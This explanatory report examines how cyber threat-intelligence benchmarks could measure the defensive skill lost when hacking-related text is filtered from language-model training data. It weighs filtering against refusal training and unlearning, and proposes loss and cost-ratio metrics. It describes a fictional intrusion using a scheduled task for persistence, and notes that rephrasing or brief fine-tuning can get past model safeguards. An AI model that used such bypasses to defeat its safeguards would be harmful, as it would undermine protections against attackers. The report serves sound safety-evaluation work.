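# Threat Intelligence Benchmarks as Measures of What Cyber Data Filtering Costs

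## Threat intelligence and the filtering of training data

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers, their methods and their targets that security staff collect and analyse for use in defence. *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also requires that someone has processed the information enough to give context for a decision. The raw material, according to NIST's *threat information*, includes traces of attacks, attackers' usual procedures, security alerts, published reports and the settings of defensive tools. Analysts read this material to decide, for example, which flaw to repair first or whether a strange event on the network is urgent enough to phone someone at night.

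Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do some of this reading. They learned to do it from text that included a great deal about hacking. That knowledge could also help an attacker, so some researchers propose removing hacking-related documents before a model learns from them, a practice known as pretraining data filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such methods as an effective way to limit what models know about creating cyber or biological attacks. But defenders learn from much of the same text, and a model trained without it may be less useful to them. Threat intelligence benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with agreed answers, offer a way to measure any loss.

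### One intrusion and the documents it produces

The intrusion below is fictional, and so are the company, the software and the attackers.

Quayline is a program that companies install on a server so that customers can send them large files. A freight company called Harrow runs it. In March a group of attackers notices that Quayline accepts files without a login and never checks their type. They send it a small program, which the server runs. The program installs malware called Tinroof and registers it with the Windows Task Scheduler under a name that looks like a routine update. Windows starts Tinroof every morning, and Tinroof copies the day's invoices to a machine the attackers control. Six weeks later an administrator at Harrow sees unexplained traffic leaving the network at six in the morning and calls in a security firm.

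The firm publishes an intrusion writeup, a step-by-step account of the attack from the first upload to the theft of the invoices. It includes the file names, the name of the scheduled task and the address that received the data. In one paragraph, the firm's analysts use the address and the style of the code to argue that a group they track as Copper Heron was responsible. The last half page advises readers to update Quayline, look for the task and block the address. A reader who skipped straight to the advice could protect a network this month, but would probably not recognise the same attackers after they had moved to a new address and renamed the task.

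MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, uses writeups of this kind to maintain ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. According to MITRE's *Get Started* page, a tactic is the reason for an action, a technique is the way of achieving it, a sub-technique is a more specific version of the technique, and a procedure is what a particular attacker has done. At Harrow, the tactic was persistence, which means the malware survives a restart. The technique was Scheduled Task/Job (T1053), whose Windows version is the sub-technique T1053.005. Tinroof's fake update is a procedure, which MITRE would record in a line or two with a reference to the writeup.

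The real entry for that Windows sub-technique, MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), contains far more about attacks than about defense. It opens with three paragraphs on how adversaries abuse the Task Scheduler and hide the tasks they create. About 190 examples follow, most of them one or two sentences on a group, a campaign or a piece of malware, and some reproduce the attacker's command. The entry lists only four mitigations and one detection strategy. Other entries are less lopsided, such as MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017), the parent entry for T1053, which has only two examples and five mitigations. The defensive material also refers to tools that attackers use. One mitigation in both entries directs defenders to PowerSploit, a toolkit whose modules can find scheduled tasks with weak permissions, and PowerSploit also appears among the 190 or so examples of abuse.

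The flaw in Quayline gets a separate document, a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record. The CVE Program's *About CVE* specifies one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same problem. Each record has a short description and an identifier made of the year and a number. For Quayline, the description might be a single sentence describing an attack: "Quayline before version 4.2 allows remote, unauthenticated attackers to upload and run files of any type."

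Analysts then attach two labels to the record. One comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the types of weakness that cause vulnerabilities. Quayline's belongs under CWE-434, the unrestricted upload of dangerous file types, and a developer who sees that label knows what kind of mistake to look for elsewhere in the code. The other label is a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The basic score rests on eight judgements:

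- whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network
- how complex the attack is
- what privileges the attacker needs beforehand
- whether a user has to take part
- whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component
- how badly the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability, judged separately

Quayline's flaw is rated as severe on nearly all of the eight judgements. Anyone on the internet can exploit it easily, without a login, and can then read, change or delete whatever the server holds. A published formula turns the eight judgements into a score of 9.8. If Quayline had required an ordinary user's login, the score would have been 8.8. The analyst therefore has to work out from the description what an attacker could do and under what conditions.

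Harrow's own staff write the last document, a detection rule. They could start from MITRE's *Detection of Suspicious Scheduled Task Creation and Execution on Windows* (2025), which tells defenders to watch for new, changed or deleted tasks followed by a program running, especially under the powerful SYSTEM account. It lists the log entries to collect, including Windows security event 4698, which records that a task was created. Harrow's version raises an alert when a new task runs as SYSTEM and starts a program from Quayline's upload folder. The rule is purely defensive and a few lines long, but whoever wrote it had to know what the attackers had done.

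Most of the text in this file thus describes an attack, although defenders wrote all of it for other defenders. MITRE likewise justifies ATT&CK on the ground that defenders can learn a lot from their adversaries. It is less clear how much an attacker would gain from the Harrow file. Working attack code for Quayline would surely be more useful to an attacker than an account of how Harrow lost its invoices. But defensive and offensive text overlap almost completely in vocabulary and subject, which makes filtering awkward in security.

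### Filtering, refusal and unlearning

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. Software has the model predict each next word in an enormous collection of text, and after each prediction it adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word slightly more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model picks up that T1053 means a scheduled task because the two occur together in ATT&CK entries, writeups and training manuals. In post-training, developers then refine the model with smaller sets of examples and with feedback on its answers, for instance to make it a polite assistant.

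Pretraining data filtering happens before any of this. The developer finds and removes documents or passages that the model should never see. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology, to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining collection, stayed in without further review. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples, which estimated how likely each document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team removed documents that scored above a set threshold. They also trained a model on data filtered with the word list alone, a cruder and stricter method.

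A similar word list for hacking would presumably contain "malware", "payload" and "persistence", and would flag the Harrow writeup within a paragraph. The classifier would then have a harder task than the one in biology. O'Brien and colleagues could train theirs on two separate sets of documents, one standing in for dangerous knowledge and one covering general biology, but the Harrow writeup would belong in both the dangerous and the general set for cybersecurity.

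Developers have other ways to keep a model from helping attackers, and Bengio and colleagues list two of them beside the curation of data. Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, including requests in disguise. Machine unlearning uses specialised training to suppress a capability that the model already has. The differences show up if one asks how Tinroof survived a restart:

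- A model with refusal training has read the writeup and declines to answer, though a clever rephrasing may still get the answer out of it.
- A model after unlearning has read the writeup too. Further training has suppressed what it learnt, possibly with side effects on neighbouring knowledge, and the suppression may not last.
- A filtered model never read the writeup. It can guess, and it may guess well, because scheduled tasks are such a common trick.

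The main argument for filtering, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, is that its effect is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training or fewer have consistently undone existing safeguards on such models. An attacker cannot recover knowledge that a filtered model never learned, and has to supply it from outside.

When a model with refusal training scores badly on a security test, the score reflects both what it doesn't know and what it won't answer, and a different prompt may change it. A filtered model's wrong answers are better evidence about what it knows, but they are harder to correct. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that a developer may discover a bad choice of data only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again. This is a good reason to use small models to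 estimate how much capability a filter removes before applying it to a large one.

### CTIBench

The best-known set of tests for this kind of work is CTIBench, which four researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology presented at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024), in *CTIBench*, argued that general language benchmarks missed the practical side of security and that earlier security benchmarks mostly tested memory or a narrow speciality. Their suite has 4,610 examples, according to Alam and colleagues' project page, in five tasks:

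- CTI-MCQ asks multiple-choice questions about threat knowledge, such as what a technique is for or how to mitigate it.
- CTI-RCM, for root cause mapping, gives the description from a CVE record and asks for the CWE type.
- CTI-VSP, for vulnerability severity prediction, gives the same kind of description and asks for the judgements behind the CVSS score.
- CTI-ATE, for attack technique extraction, gives an account of what a piece of malware did and asks for the ATT&CK identifiers.
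- CTI-TAA, for threat actor attribution, gives a report without the attackers' name and asks who they were.

Each document from Harrow except the detection rule has a counterpart here. A model could read the sentence about Quayline and answer CWE-434. It could also read the writeup and answer T1053, and it might also identify Copper Heron.

Alam and colleagues built CTIBench to test whether security analysts could rely on a model's answers, since false intelligence could do serious damage in a real incident. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), on police use of AI in the first response to a cyber incident, likewise places CTIBench among tests of a model's practical utility, together with AthenaBench, a successor that refreshes its questions from live sources. The CTIBench comparison cannot isolate the effect of a filter, because the five existing models it covered differed in size, maker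 and training data all at once, and a gap between two of them has many possible causes. Attributing a gap to a filter requires two models with the same training apart from the removed text.

### What a filter might cost

Suppose a developer removes every document like the Harrow writeup from its training data. Which of an analyst's skills would the resulting model lack, how large would the drop be, and would the five tasks of CTIBench show it?

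The *Singapore Consensus* suggests that developers could share filters for child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols, because no developer benefits from having such text in its training data. Intrusion writeups are different, since a security company would want its model trained on as many as possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes the same trade-off for programming, a skill that has great legitimate value but can also serve an attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking capabilities when they are so closely intertwined with defensive ones.

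Filtering will probably weaken some skills more than others. Naming Copper Heron requires some knowledge of its past activity, which is recorded mostly in intrusion writeups. Scoring the Quayline flaw requires knowledge of the CVSS standard, which a filter aimed at attacks might not remove, and a description of the flaw, which the test supplies. Recognising a scheduled task as a means of persistence falls somewhere between, because administrators' manuals also explain scheduled tasks, though not their malicious use. No filter catches everything, since news sites and forums repeat what writeups contain, and a few surviving copies may be enough to preserve part of a skill.

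The tests could also understate or overstate the loss from filtering. A task that includes the whole report in the prompt may hide a real loss, because the prompt supplies information that the filter removed. The multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the loss, because many of them come from ATT&CK's own pages. A filter that removed those pages could lower the score sharply but make little difference to a working analyst, who can look up an identifier in seconds.

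## Deciding what the filter removes and which loss to count

How much a filtered model loses depends first on what the filter removed, and the term "cyber data" is too vague to specify that. One developer might delete every page that discusses malware, while another deletes only working attack code. Both could truthfully say they filtered cyber data, but the first model would probably do much worse on CTIBench than the second. The loss from filtering cyber data is therefore undefined until the developer specifies which text was removed.

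### Five kinds of cyber text

Harrow's file suggests a rough division into five kinds. Two teams that trained security models have published counts of the sources they collected, which give some idea of how much of each kind exists. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes an open security assistant, and *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models for similar work. Both teams count in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads, but they split words differently, so their counts are only roughly comparable.

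- Taxonomies, such as ATT&CK and CWE, name and number techniques and weaknesses. Suryanto and colleagues took 3,590 entries from these two and from CAPEC, a related catalogue of attack patterns, for about 10 million tokens.
- Vulnerability records describe single flaws. The same team took 194,134 of them, about 60 million tokens, from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST adds details such as severity scores and weakness types to CVE records.
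- Intrusion writeups recount real attacks. The nearest category in the RedSage collection is security news, with 13,959 articles and 20 million tokens. Ovadia and colleagues list 3,506 security reports with 8.6 million tokens.
- Exploit code and tool manuals explain how to break in. The RedSage collection has 5,055 documents of this kind, about 44 million tokens. They include hacking tutorials, accounts of break-ins at practice machines, and manuals for Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with attack tools for security testing.
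- Defensive guidance explains how to protect a system. NIST's publications and the advice of OWASP, a foundation for application security, come to 1,140 documents and 31 million tokens.

Some documents belong to two kinds. Ovadia and colleagues include Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate ATT&CK techniques. A defender at Harrow could run one to check whether a suspicious scheduled task sets off the alarm, but the test also gives instructions for creating that task. Accounts of breaking into practice machines read much like intrusion writeups, although the machines were set up to be attacked. A developer has to decide whether the filter should remove such documents, and the decision will affect the measured loss.

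### How much text is at stake

These hand-picked sources are a tiny part of the security text on the web. Suryanto and colleagues also ran a classifier over FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web pages from 2013 to 2024. It marked about 125 million documents as cybersecurity, or 89.8 billion tokens. FineWeb held about 17.2 trillion tokens by the count in the paper's appendix, so the marked text made up 0.52% of the whole. The main text rounds FineWeb to 15 trillion, which would give 0.60%. (One sentence in the appendix gives 0.77%, which neither total produces.)

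A smaller figure from the same work, 52 million documents and 46.8 billion tokens, describes the collection after the team had mixed in general educational pages and removed near-duplicates, so it does not measure the amount of security text. Removing near-duplicates cut the collection by more than half. Many security pages evidently exist in several copies, and a filter has to catch all of them.

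Removing half a percent of the text would barely reduce the volume of training data, so most of the loss would be in skills that the removed text taught. But a developer could remove everything the classifier marked, or only the groups of hand-picked RedSage sources listed above, and call either one a cyber filter. Those sources add up to about 165 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the marked text. Removing only them might do more damage per token, since the official names and labels come from ATT&CK and the NVD.

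### What different filters would remove

The broadest option is a topic filter, which removes whatever a classifier like RedSage's marks as cybersecurity. Suryanto and colleagues trained the RedSage classifier on Reddit and StackExchange posts and arXiv research papers, using forum categories, tags and keywords as labels. It would probably give the same label to a question about setting up a firewall and a post explaining how to get past one. The filter would remove all five kinds of text, including the NIST guidance.

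No classifier identifies security documents perfectly. On a validation set, the RedSage classifier found 90.2% of the security documents, and 93.8% of the documents it marked were about security. Those figures may overstate how well a filter would work on the web. They imply that roughly one document in six in the validation set was about security, whereas the classifier marked only about one in 200 on the web. When security pages are so rare, wrongly marking even a small share of ordinary pages can mean that much of the removed text is harmless. Missed security documents may matter more, because if the filter misses one in ten, the model still trains on a great many of them.

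One proposal for frontier models would remove every CVE record, along with material on types of vulnerability, techniques for exploiting them, the protections that operating systems use against them, and tools from attack kits to antivirus software. Its proponent considers the removal of technical accounts of real incidents more debatable. The argument for removing CVE records is that programmers don't need the details of old vulnerabilities to write safe code, while attackers can use them against machines that nobody has updated. The proponent also expects current models to need many examples to learn anything, so that a modest number of missed documents would do little harm. Rathi and Radford (2026), however, worry in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a model that learns efficiently might pick up a skill from a few mislabelled examples.

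One objection to filtering is that a model ignorant of security will write insecure code, and that hurried users will run it. Proponents of filtering reply that a developer can keep text on common vulnerabilities and how to avoid them. This seems a fair answer for programmers, but it doesn't help a threat analyst much. An NVD record usually pairs the description of a flaw with its weakness type and severity score, which a model has to work out in two of the CTIBench tasks. Removing the whole database would therefore remove about 194,000 worked examples of those tasks.

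The filtered model would still have the description in the prompt. Part of any drop in its score might not reflect lost skill, because the unfiltered model may have been trained on the records used in the test, including the answers. Ovadia and colleagues removed those records from their source material before training. A developer who skips this step would count missing memorized answers as lost ability.

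A narrower filter would target actionable attack detail, text that would help somebody carry out an attack. The blog posts in MiST's source material show what it might remove from the literature defenders read. Ovadia and colleagues collected 7,916 posts from security news feeds and had a language model, GPT-5-Mini, score each from 1 to 10 for how much of it was in English and for its relevance to threat intelligence. Posts that focused strongly on topics such as attackers, malware, vulnerabilities and techniques belonged at the top of the relevance scale, and posts about security in general belonged in the middle. The team wanted to keep concrete, actionable descriptions of threats and real incidents and drop "high-level or purely defensive commentary". They kept 2,995 posts, or 38%.

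A hazard filter would remove largely the same 2,995 posts. The Harrow writeup would score near the top for MiST's purposes, and a developer worried about attackers would remove it among the first. The remaining posts would include some that Ovadia and colleagues had judged of little use for training an analyst. The two selections would not match exactly, because the GPT-5-Mini score measured relevance, not danger. A post listing Copper Heron's past victims, for example, could be highly relevant but useless to an attacker.

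Both filters described so far could remove whole documents or only parts of them. Rathi and Radford label individual tokens. In one version of their method, a marked token stays in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the token, which hides it from the model. In their experiments on medicine and biology, filtering tokens did less collateral damage than removing whole documents. If a token filter targeted attack detail in Harrow's writeup, it might hide the upload request and the command that created the scheduled task, and leave the paragraph on Copper Heron and the advice at the end. A model could then still learn who attacked Harrow and what to do about it.

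The table gives the likely effect of each filter, predicted from how the filter works. A real classifier would depart from every prediction in some cases.

| Kind of text | Broad topic filter | Whole-document filter for attack detail | Token-level filter for attack detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomies | Removes nearly all | Keeps most, but may remove entries full of attackers' commands | Keeps the entries and hides the commands |
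| Vulnerability records | Removes nearly all | Keeps most, since a one-sentence description is rarely enough to act on | Keeps nearly all |
| Intrusion writeups | Removes nearly all | Removes most | Keeps the story, the attribution and the advice |
| Exploit code and tool manuals | Removes nearly all | Removes nearly all | Leaves little but introductions |
| Defensive guidance | Removes most | Keeps most, except tests that reproduce an attack | Keeps nearly all |

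A filter's threshold matters as well as its target. Rathi and Radford varied their threshold so that the filter removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. A description of a cyber filter should therefore state its target, whether it removes documents or tokens, and how strict it is. Without those details, another team cannot repeat the measurement or tell whether a second filter is the same one.

### What developers have disclosed

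Public statements by developers are much vaguer than this. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, that it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It did not name the method. Possible methods include filtering the pretraining data, unlearning, and changing the post-training exercises. Anthropic also gave no defensive score with the statement, so a security team could not tell how much defensive capability it would lose.

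It is also unclear how much the efforts achieved. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi summarised the model's cyber results as similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was notably better at programming, so one might have expected its cyber skills to improve too, and the flat results could mean that the efforts worked. They could also mean that the efforts did nothing and the model's other improvements did little for its cyber skills. Only a comparison with a second Opus 4.7, trained without the efforts, could show which explanation is right.

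Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests, which makes it harder for outsiders to see what the model knows. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the next version, Opus 4.8, was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber evaluations without safeguards, but that the two were comparable with safeguards on. Someone who tested only the public versions would have missed the difference. To measure the loss from filtering, evaluators therefore need access to both models without such safeguards.

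In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", whose security skills probably came from general improvement. This doesn't establish that cyber data was removed, since a model with no special security training could still have been trained on every intrusion writeup on the web. The card lists classification among the methods for cleaning the training data, but its account of those methods doesn't list any removed topics. Its five cyber capability evaluations include ExploitBench and ExploitGym but not CTIBench. The card covers secure and defensive coding under safeguards, separately from the capability evaluations.

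None of these disclosures shows how much performance a model loses to filtering. Each lacks, at a minimum, both a description of the removed text and a score from an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. A developer could supply both without releasing the model or the data.

### Putting a number on the loss

Suppose a developer has specified the filter and trained the two models. Let S be a model's score on a test. The simplest measure is the raw loss:

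raw loss = S(unfiltered) − S(filtered)

This works for any test where a higher score is better. For a test that measures error, where a lower score is better, the two terms are reversed.

Raw losses from different tests are hard to compare, because guessing earns more on some tests than on others. The multiple-choice questions in CTIBench have four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25% of them right. A model that has to produce an ATT&CK identifier from memory will almost never hit the right one by luck. Let c be the score that guessing would earn. The relative loss is the share of the above-chance score that disappears:

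relative loss = [S(unfiltered) − S(filtered)] ÷ [S(unfiltered) − c]

The numbers from here to the end of the table are invented. If filtering lowers a model's score from 70% to 58% on a four-option test, the raw loss is 12 points. The original score was 45 points above chance, so the relative loss is 27%. On a test where guessing earns nothing, the same fall would be a relative loss of 17%. A filtered model that falls to 25% on the four-option test has a relative loss of 100%, which makes sense because it is now guessing. Some tasks need a floor higher than chance. On the weakness-mapping task, a program that always answered with the most common weakness would beat random guessing without understanding anything, so a careful developer would use its score as c.

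The formula is unreliable if the unfiltered model scores barely above chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. Rathi and Radford had this problem in medicine. Their smaller unfiltered models scored too low on multiple-choice questions for the team to measure the filter's effect, so it used those questions only for its largest models.

A defensive loss also has to be set against what the filter achieved, which requires an offensive test, such as a set of practice machines to break into. The cost ratio compares the two:

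cost ratio = relative loss on the defensive task ÷ relative loss on the offensive test

A lower ratio means the developer gives up less defensive skill for each unit of offensive skill removed. The developer could also compare the raw losses, but a point on a multiple-choice test is hardly equivalent to a point on a break-in test.

A hypothetical unfiltered model scores 70% on the four-option threat intelligence test and breaks into 40% of the practice machines, where guessing scores zero. The developer then trains three more models, each with a different filter.

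| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive score (unfiltered: 70%) | 58% | 64% | 69% |
| Offensive score (unfiltered: 40%) | 10% | 34% | 36% |
| Raw defensive loss | 12 points | 6 points | 1 point |
| Relative defensive loss | 27% | 13% | 2% |
| Relative offensive loss | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Cost ratio | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

Filters can't be ranked by defensive loss alone, because a filter that removes nothing would always rank first. B lowers the defensive scores half as much as A, so a developer who looked only at those scores would prefer it. But B leaves the model almost as good at breaking into machines as before, while A removes three quarters of that ability. For each unit of offensive ability removed, B lowers the defensive scores about two and a half times as much as A.

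The ratio can also mislead. C has the best ratio of the three, but it leaves attackers with nine tenths of the capability they had. Its ratio also depends on a defensive loss of only one point, which could easily be due to chance. If the true loss were three points, the ratio would be 0.67 and C would no longer look better than A. When a filter has barely affected the offensive score, the ratio can take almost any value. Developers should publish both losses along with the ratio.

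A fairer comparison holds the offensive score fixed. Rathi and Radford did this in medicine by training models at many thresholds and comparing how well they handled biology text when they were equally bad at medical text. For security, one would tighten B until it also brought the offensive score down to 10%, then see which model did better on analyst tasks. Each setting requires a new training run, so this is probably affordable only with small models.

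The result will depend on which offensive test is used. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind another of its models, Mythos 5, at exploiting them, so the two skills do not necessarily improve together. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities in their own software, so Anthropic's safeguards allow Opus 5 to search source code for flaws but block the same search in compiled programs, which the company regards as the more common offensive use. A test of exploitation is a better denominator for the cost ratio than a test of finding flaws in source code, which would count some losses to defenders as protection.

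The choice of defensive task matters just as much. If a filter greatly reduces performance on attribution but barely affects severity scoring, an average over the five CTIBench tasks will show a mild loss that describes neither. The loss in attribution would matter to a firm that tracks attackers, but a company that uses the model only to decide which flaws to repair first could ignore it. Developers should therefore report the tasks separately. They also need a separate test of whether the model still writes safe code, because CTIBench doesn't measure this.

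## Testing recall of threat knowledge and comprehension of reports

An examiner could ask a model about Harrow in two ways. "How did Tinroof survive a restart?" on its own is a closed-book question, which the model has to answer from memory. If the examiner also pastes the writeup into the prompt, the question becomes open-book, and the model has to find and understand the answer in the writeup.

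Filtering should lower scores most on closed-book questions whose answers appear only in the removed text. The loss should be smaller on open-book questions, but there may still be some. Security firms write for other security staff and rarely explain terms like "scheduled task", so a filtered model might find the right paragraph and misread it. These are predictions, because none of the studies in this section trained a filtered model. The studies can show what each test measures, but not how large the loss would be.

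### How Alam and colleagues made CTI-MCQ

CTI-MCQ, the multiple-choice part of CTIBench, is closed-book. Alam and colleagues gave GPT-4o the text of web pages from ATT&CK, CWE and CAPEC, along with some standards and regulations, and had it write questions with four options each. Longer pages yielded more questions. They asked for questions suited to someone with three to five years' experience in threat intelligence. For ATT&CK pages, they also told GPT-4o to include the technique's identifier and full name wherever possible.

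The team then drew about 3,000 questions at random and checked them by hand against the source pages. They removed questions that had several right options or could not be answered from the page, and they corrected GPT-4o's wrong answers. They also added a few questions from public quizzes. The finished test has 2,500 questions, according to the paper, but it lists sources for only 2,400 of them: 1,578 from MITRE, 750 from CWE, 40 from manual collection and 32 from standards and frameworks.

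Five models took the test in 2024, and there were 293 questions that all five got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, their scores imply that all five would have missed only about 15 of the same questions. Some of the 293 must therefore be unusually hard or have a doubtful answer. Alam and colleagues found that these questions concerned mitigations and attackers' tools and techniques. One asks which mitigation helps to stop attackers with low permissions from creating system services. The official answer is privileged account management, but an experienced administrator might also defend restricting file and directory permissions, which is marked wrong. Another asks which of four malware families waits for a "magic packet", a network message containing a special value. The answer is Penquin, which a model could hardly work out without having read about that malware.

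Questions like these don't help measure the effect of filtering if the unfiltered model also gets them wrong. A stronger unfiltered model might get some of them right, and the Penquin question would then be a good test of what the filter removed.

The models generally did better on questions from CWE than on those from ATT&CK, which Alam and colleagues attribute to ATT&CK changing more often. A filter aimed at attack detail would probably leave most CWE material in the training data, so the CWE questions would dilute any loss in the overall score. If filtering lowered accuracy by 15 points on the 1,578 MITRE questions and had no effect on the others, the overall score would fall by only about 10 points. Evaluators should therefore report scores for the two sources separately.

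Prompting the models to reason before they answered did not consistently help. GPT-3.5's score rose from 54% to 59%, the smaller of two Llama 3 models fell from 61% to 56%, and the other three changed by less than a percentage point. Alam and colleagues suspect that the test relies mainly on memorization, which would fit these results because reasoning rarely supplies a fact that a model never learned.

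### Memory of the catalogue and memory of the writeups

However, CTI-MCQ mostly tests memory of the catalogues. Suppose MITRE added Tinroof to ATT&CK with a single line saying that it creates a scheduled task disguised as an update. From that line, GPT-4o might generate the question "Which malware uses T1053.005, Scheduled Task, to pose as a software update?" A model trained on the ATT&CK line could answer without having seen the security firm's writeup. One trained only on the writeup would have far more information about the attack, but it might not recognise the identifier if the firm never used it.

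A filter that removed every intrusion writeup but kept ATT&CK might therefore barely change the CTI-MCQ score. The model would still lose most of the information that writeups contain but ATT&CK doesn't, such as the order of the attackers' steps or why the analysts suspected Copper Heron.

A fairly simple remedy would be to follow the same procedure with writeups in place of catalogue pages, and keep only questions about details that ATT&CK omits, such as "What did Harrow's administrator notice first?" Few analysts need to know that from memory, but a large set of such questions would show whether the filter had removed the writeups' content. Questions about habits that recur across several writeups would be more useful, because an analyst might well draw on that knowledge.

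### Scores in 2024 and 2026

The 2024 scores are out of date. Ovadia and colleagues published newer ones in 2026, averaged over five runs, with separate reasoning modes switched off. They also used the knowledge test from AthenaBench and three tests (MAET, CWET and KCV) from SECURE, a benchmark for the security of industrial control systems. Some of the same people made SECURE and CTIBench. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

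| Model | Year of test | CTI-MCQ | AthenaBench knowledge test | MAET | CWET | KCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 54.1 | | | | |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 61.3 | | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | 65.4 | | | | |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 65.7 | | | | |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 71.0 | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 58.2 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 87.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2026 | 62.1 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
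| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | 68.4 | 80.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2026 | 71.9 | 83.6 | 89.6 | 91.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 73.9 | 85.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| MiST-8B | 2026 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| MiST-32B | 2026 | 82.7 | 89.4 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 89.4 |

GPT-4's 2024 score is only three points below that of GPT-5.4-mini. The comparison leaves out the largest models of 2026, and a small new model may retain fewer obscure facts than a large old one, so the narrow gap doesn't mean that progress has stopped. The two MiST models, which had extra training on security text, have the highest scores in the table.

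Among the Qwen3 models, the CTI-MCQ score rises with size, from 58% for the smallest to 72% for the largest. Random guessing would score 25%, so the smallest model's score could fall by 33 points before reaching chance, and the largest model's by 47. A small model may never have learned the rarer facts in the removed text. If so, a developer who compares small models to estimate a filter's effect will underestimate the loss in a large one.

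KCV looks less promising as a test of lost knowledge. The five general-purpose models from 2026 are within about four points of each other on it, although they are almost 16 points apart on CTI-MCQ. If a weak model does nearly as well as a strong one, a filtered model may also do nearly as well as an unfiltered one, regardless of what knowledge it lost. The same five models are 10 points apart on the AthenaBench test.

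### Questions about a report

*CyberSOCEval* (Bali, Bejean and colleagues, 2025) provides a demanding set of open-book questions. The team, from Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike, produced 588 questions about 45 threat intelligence reports. Llama models drafted most of the questions, and people checked and edited them. Each question has up to six options, several of which may be right, and a model scores only if it chooses exactly the right ones. The models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 43% and 53%. Random guessing would score about 1.7%, or 2.9% if the guesser always chose two options.

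In the main test, the models received each report as images of its pages. Every model that was also tested on extracted text scored higher with the text, so the main scores partly reflect trouble with reading images. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of filtering should use the text version, especially since a small research model may not accept images. The evaluator would then have to drop questions about diagrams. On one such question, about how the attackers first got in, six models answered correctly from the images, but only OpenAI's o3 did so from the text.

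Questions can still require outside knowledge when the model is given the report. Bali and colleagues also wanted to test whether a model could identify attackers the report doesn't name and connect their behaviour to ATT&CK, and both tasks require such knowledge. They break the scores down by the report's publisher, which doesn't show how much each question depends on outside knowledge. Someone comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one would therefore first have to sort the questions by how much they depend on it.

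The team was surprised that reasoning models such as o3 gained less here than they do in mathematics and programming. It attributes this to a lack of training in reasoning about security. The models may instead have reasoned well enough but lacked some of the facts, and the published scores can't rule that out.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AttackSeqBench*, come closer to separating the report's contribution from the model's own. They used 408 reports to create questions about the order of an attack:

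- 1,697 questions ask for the tactic at some point in the sequence.
- 1,917 ask for the technique.
- 2,635 are yes-or-no questions about procedures, for example whether Tinroof copied the invoices only before it created its scheduled task.

Each model answered the same questions with and without an outline of the report. The outline left out the passage with the answer, so the model had to infer the missing step from the steps around it. The questions are hard for people too. Three security experts who tried a sample got 51% right on tactics, 71% on techniques and 64% on procedures.

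Without the outline, most models still answered 55% to 71% of the technique questions correctly, while random guessing would get 25%. They evidently learned enough in training about how attacks usually unfold to fill in many of the gaps, helped by hints in the question. A model trained without intrusion writeups would probably lack some of that knowledge, and this test might detect the loss.

Adding the outline had mixed effects. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 56% to 65% on tactics and from 55% to 70% on procedures. GPT-4o got worse on all three kinds of question, by about 2 points on tactics and 9 on each of the others. According to the paper's text, every model gained substantially on the procedure questions whose answer is no, but in its results GPT-4o fell from 44% to 27% on them. Some of the gains are also less impressive than they look. Llama 3.1 8B had been answering yes to almost everything,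 and the outline mainly made it more likely to answer no, which raised its score on the half of the questions whose answer is no and lowered it on the other half. These are all older models, but an evaluator still can't assume that a report in the prompt will make up for missing knowledge, and should measure the report's effect on the filtered and unfiltered models separately.

### The same question with and without a glossary

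If the filtered model does worse on questions about reports, its general reading comprehension may have declined, or it may only lack the vocabulary. Testing the model with a glossary can help distinguish the two.

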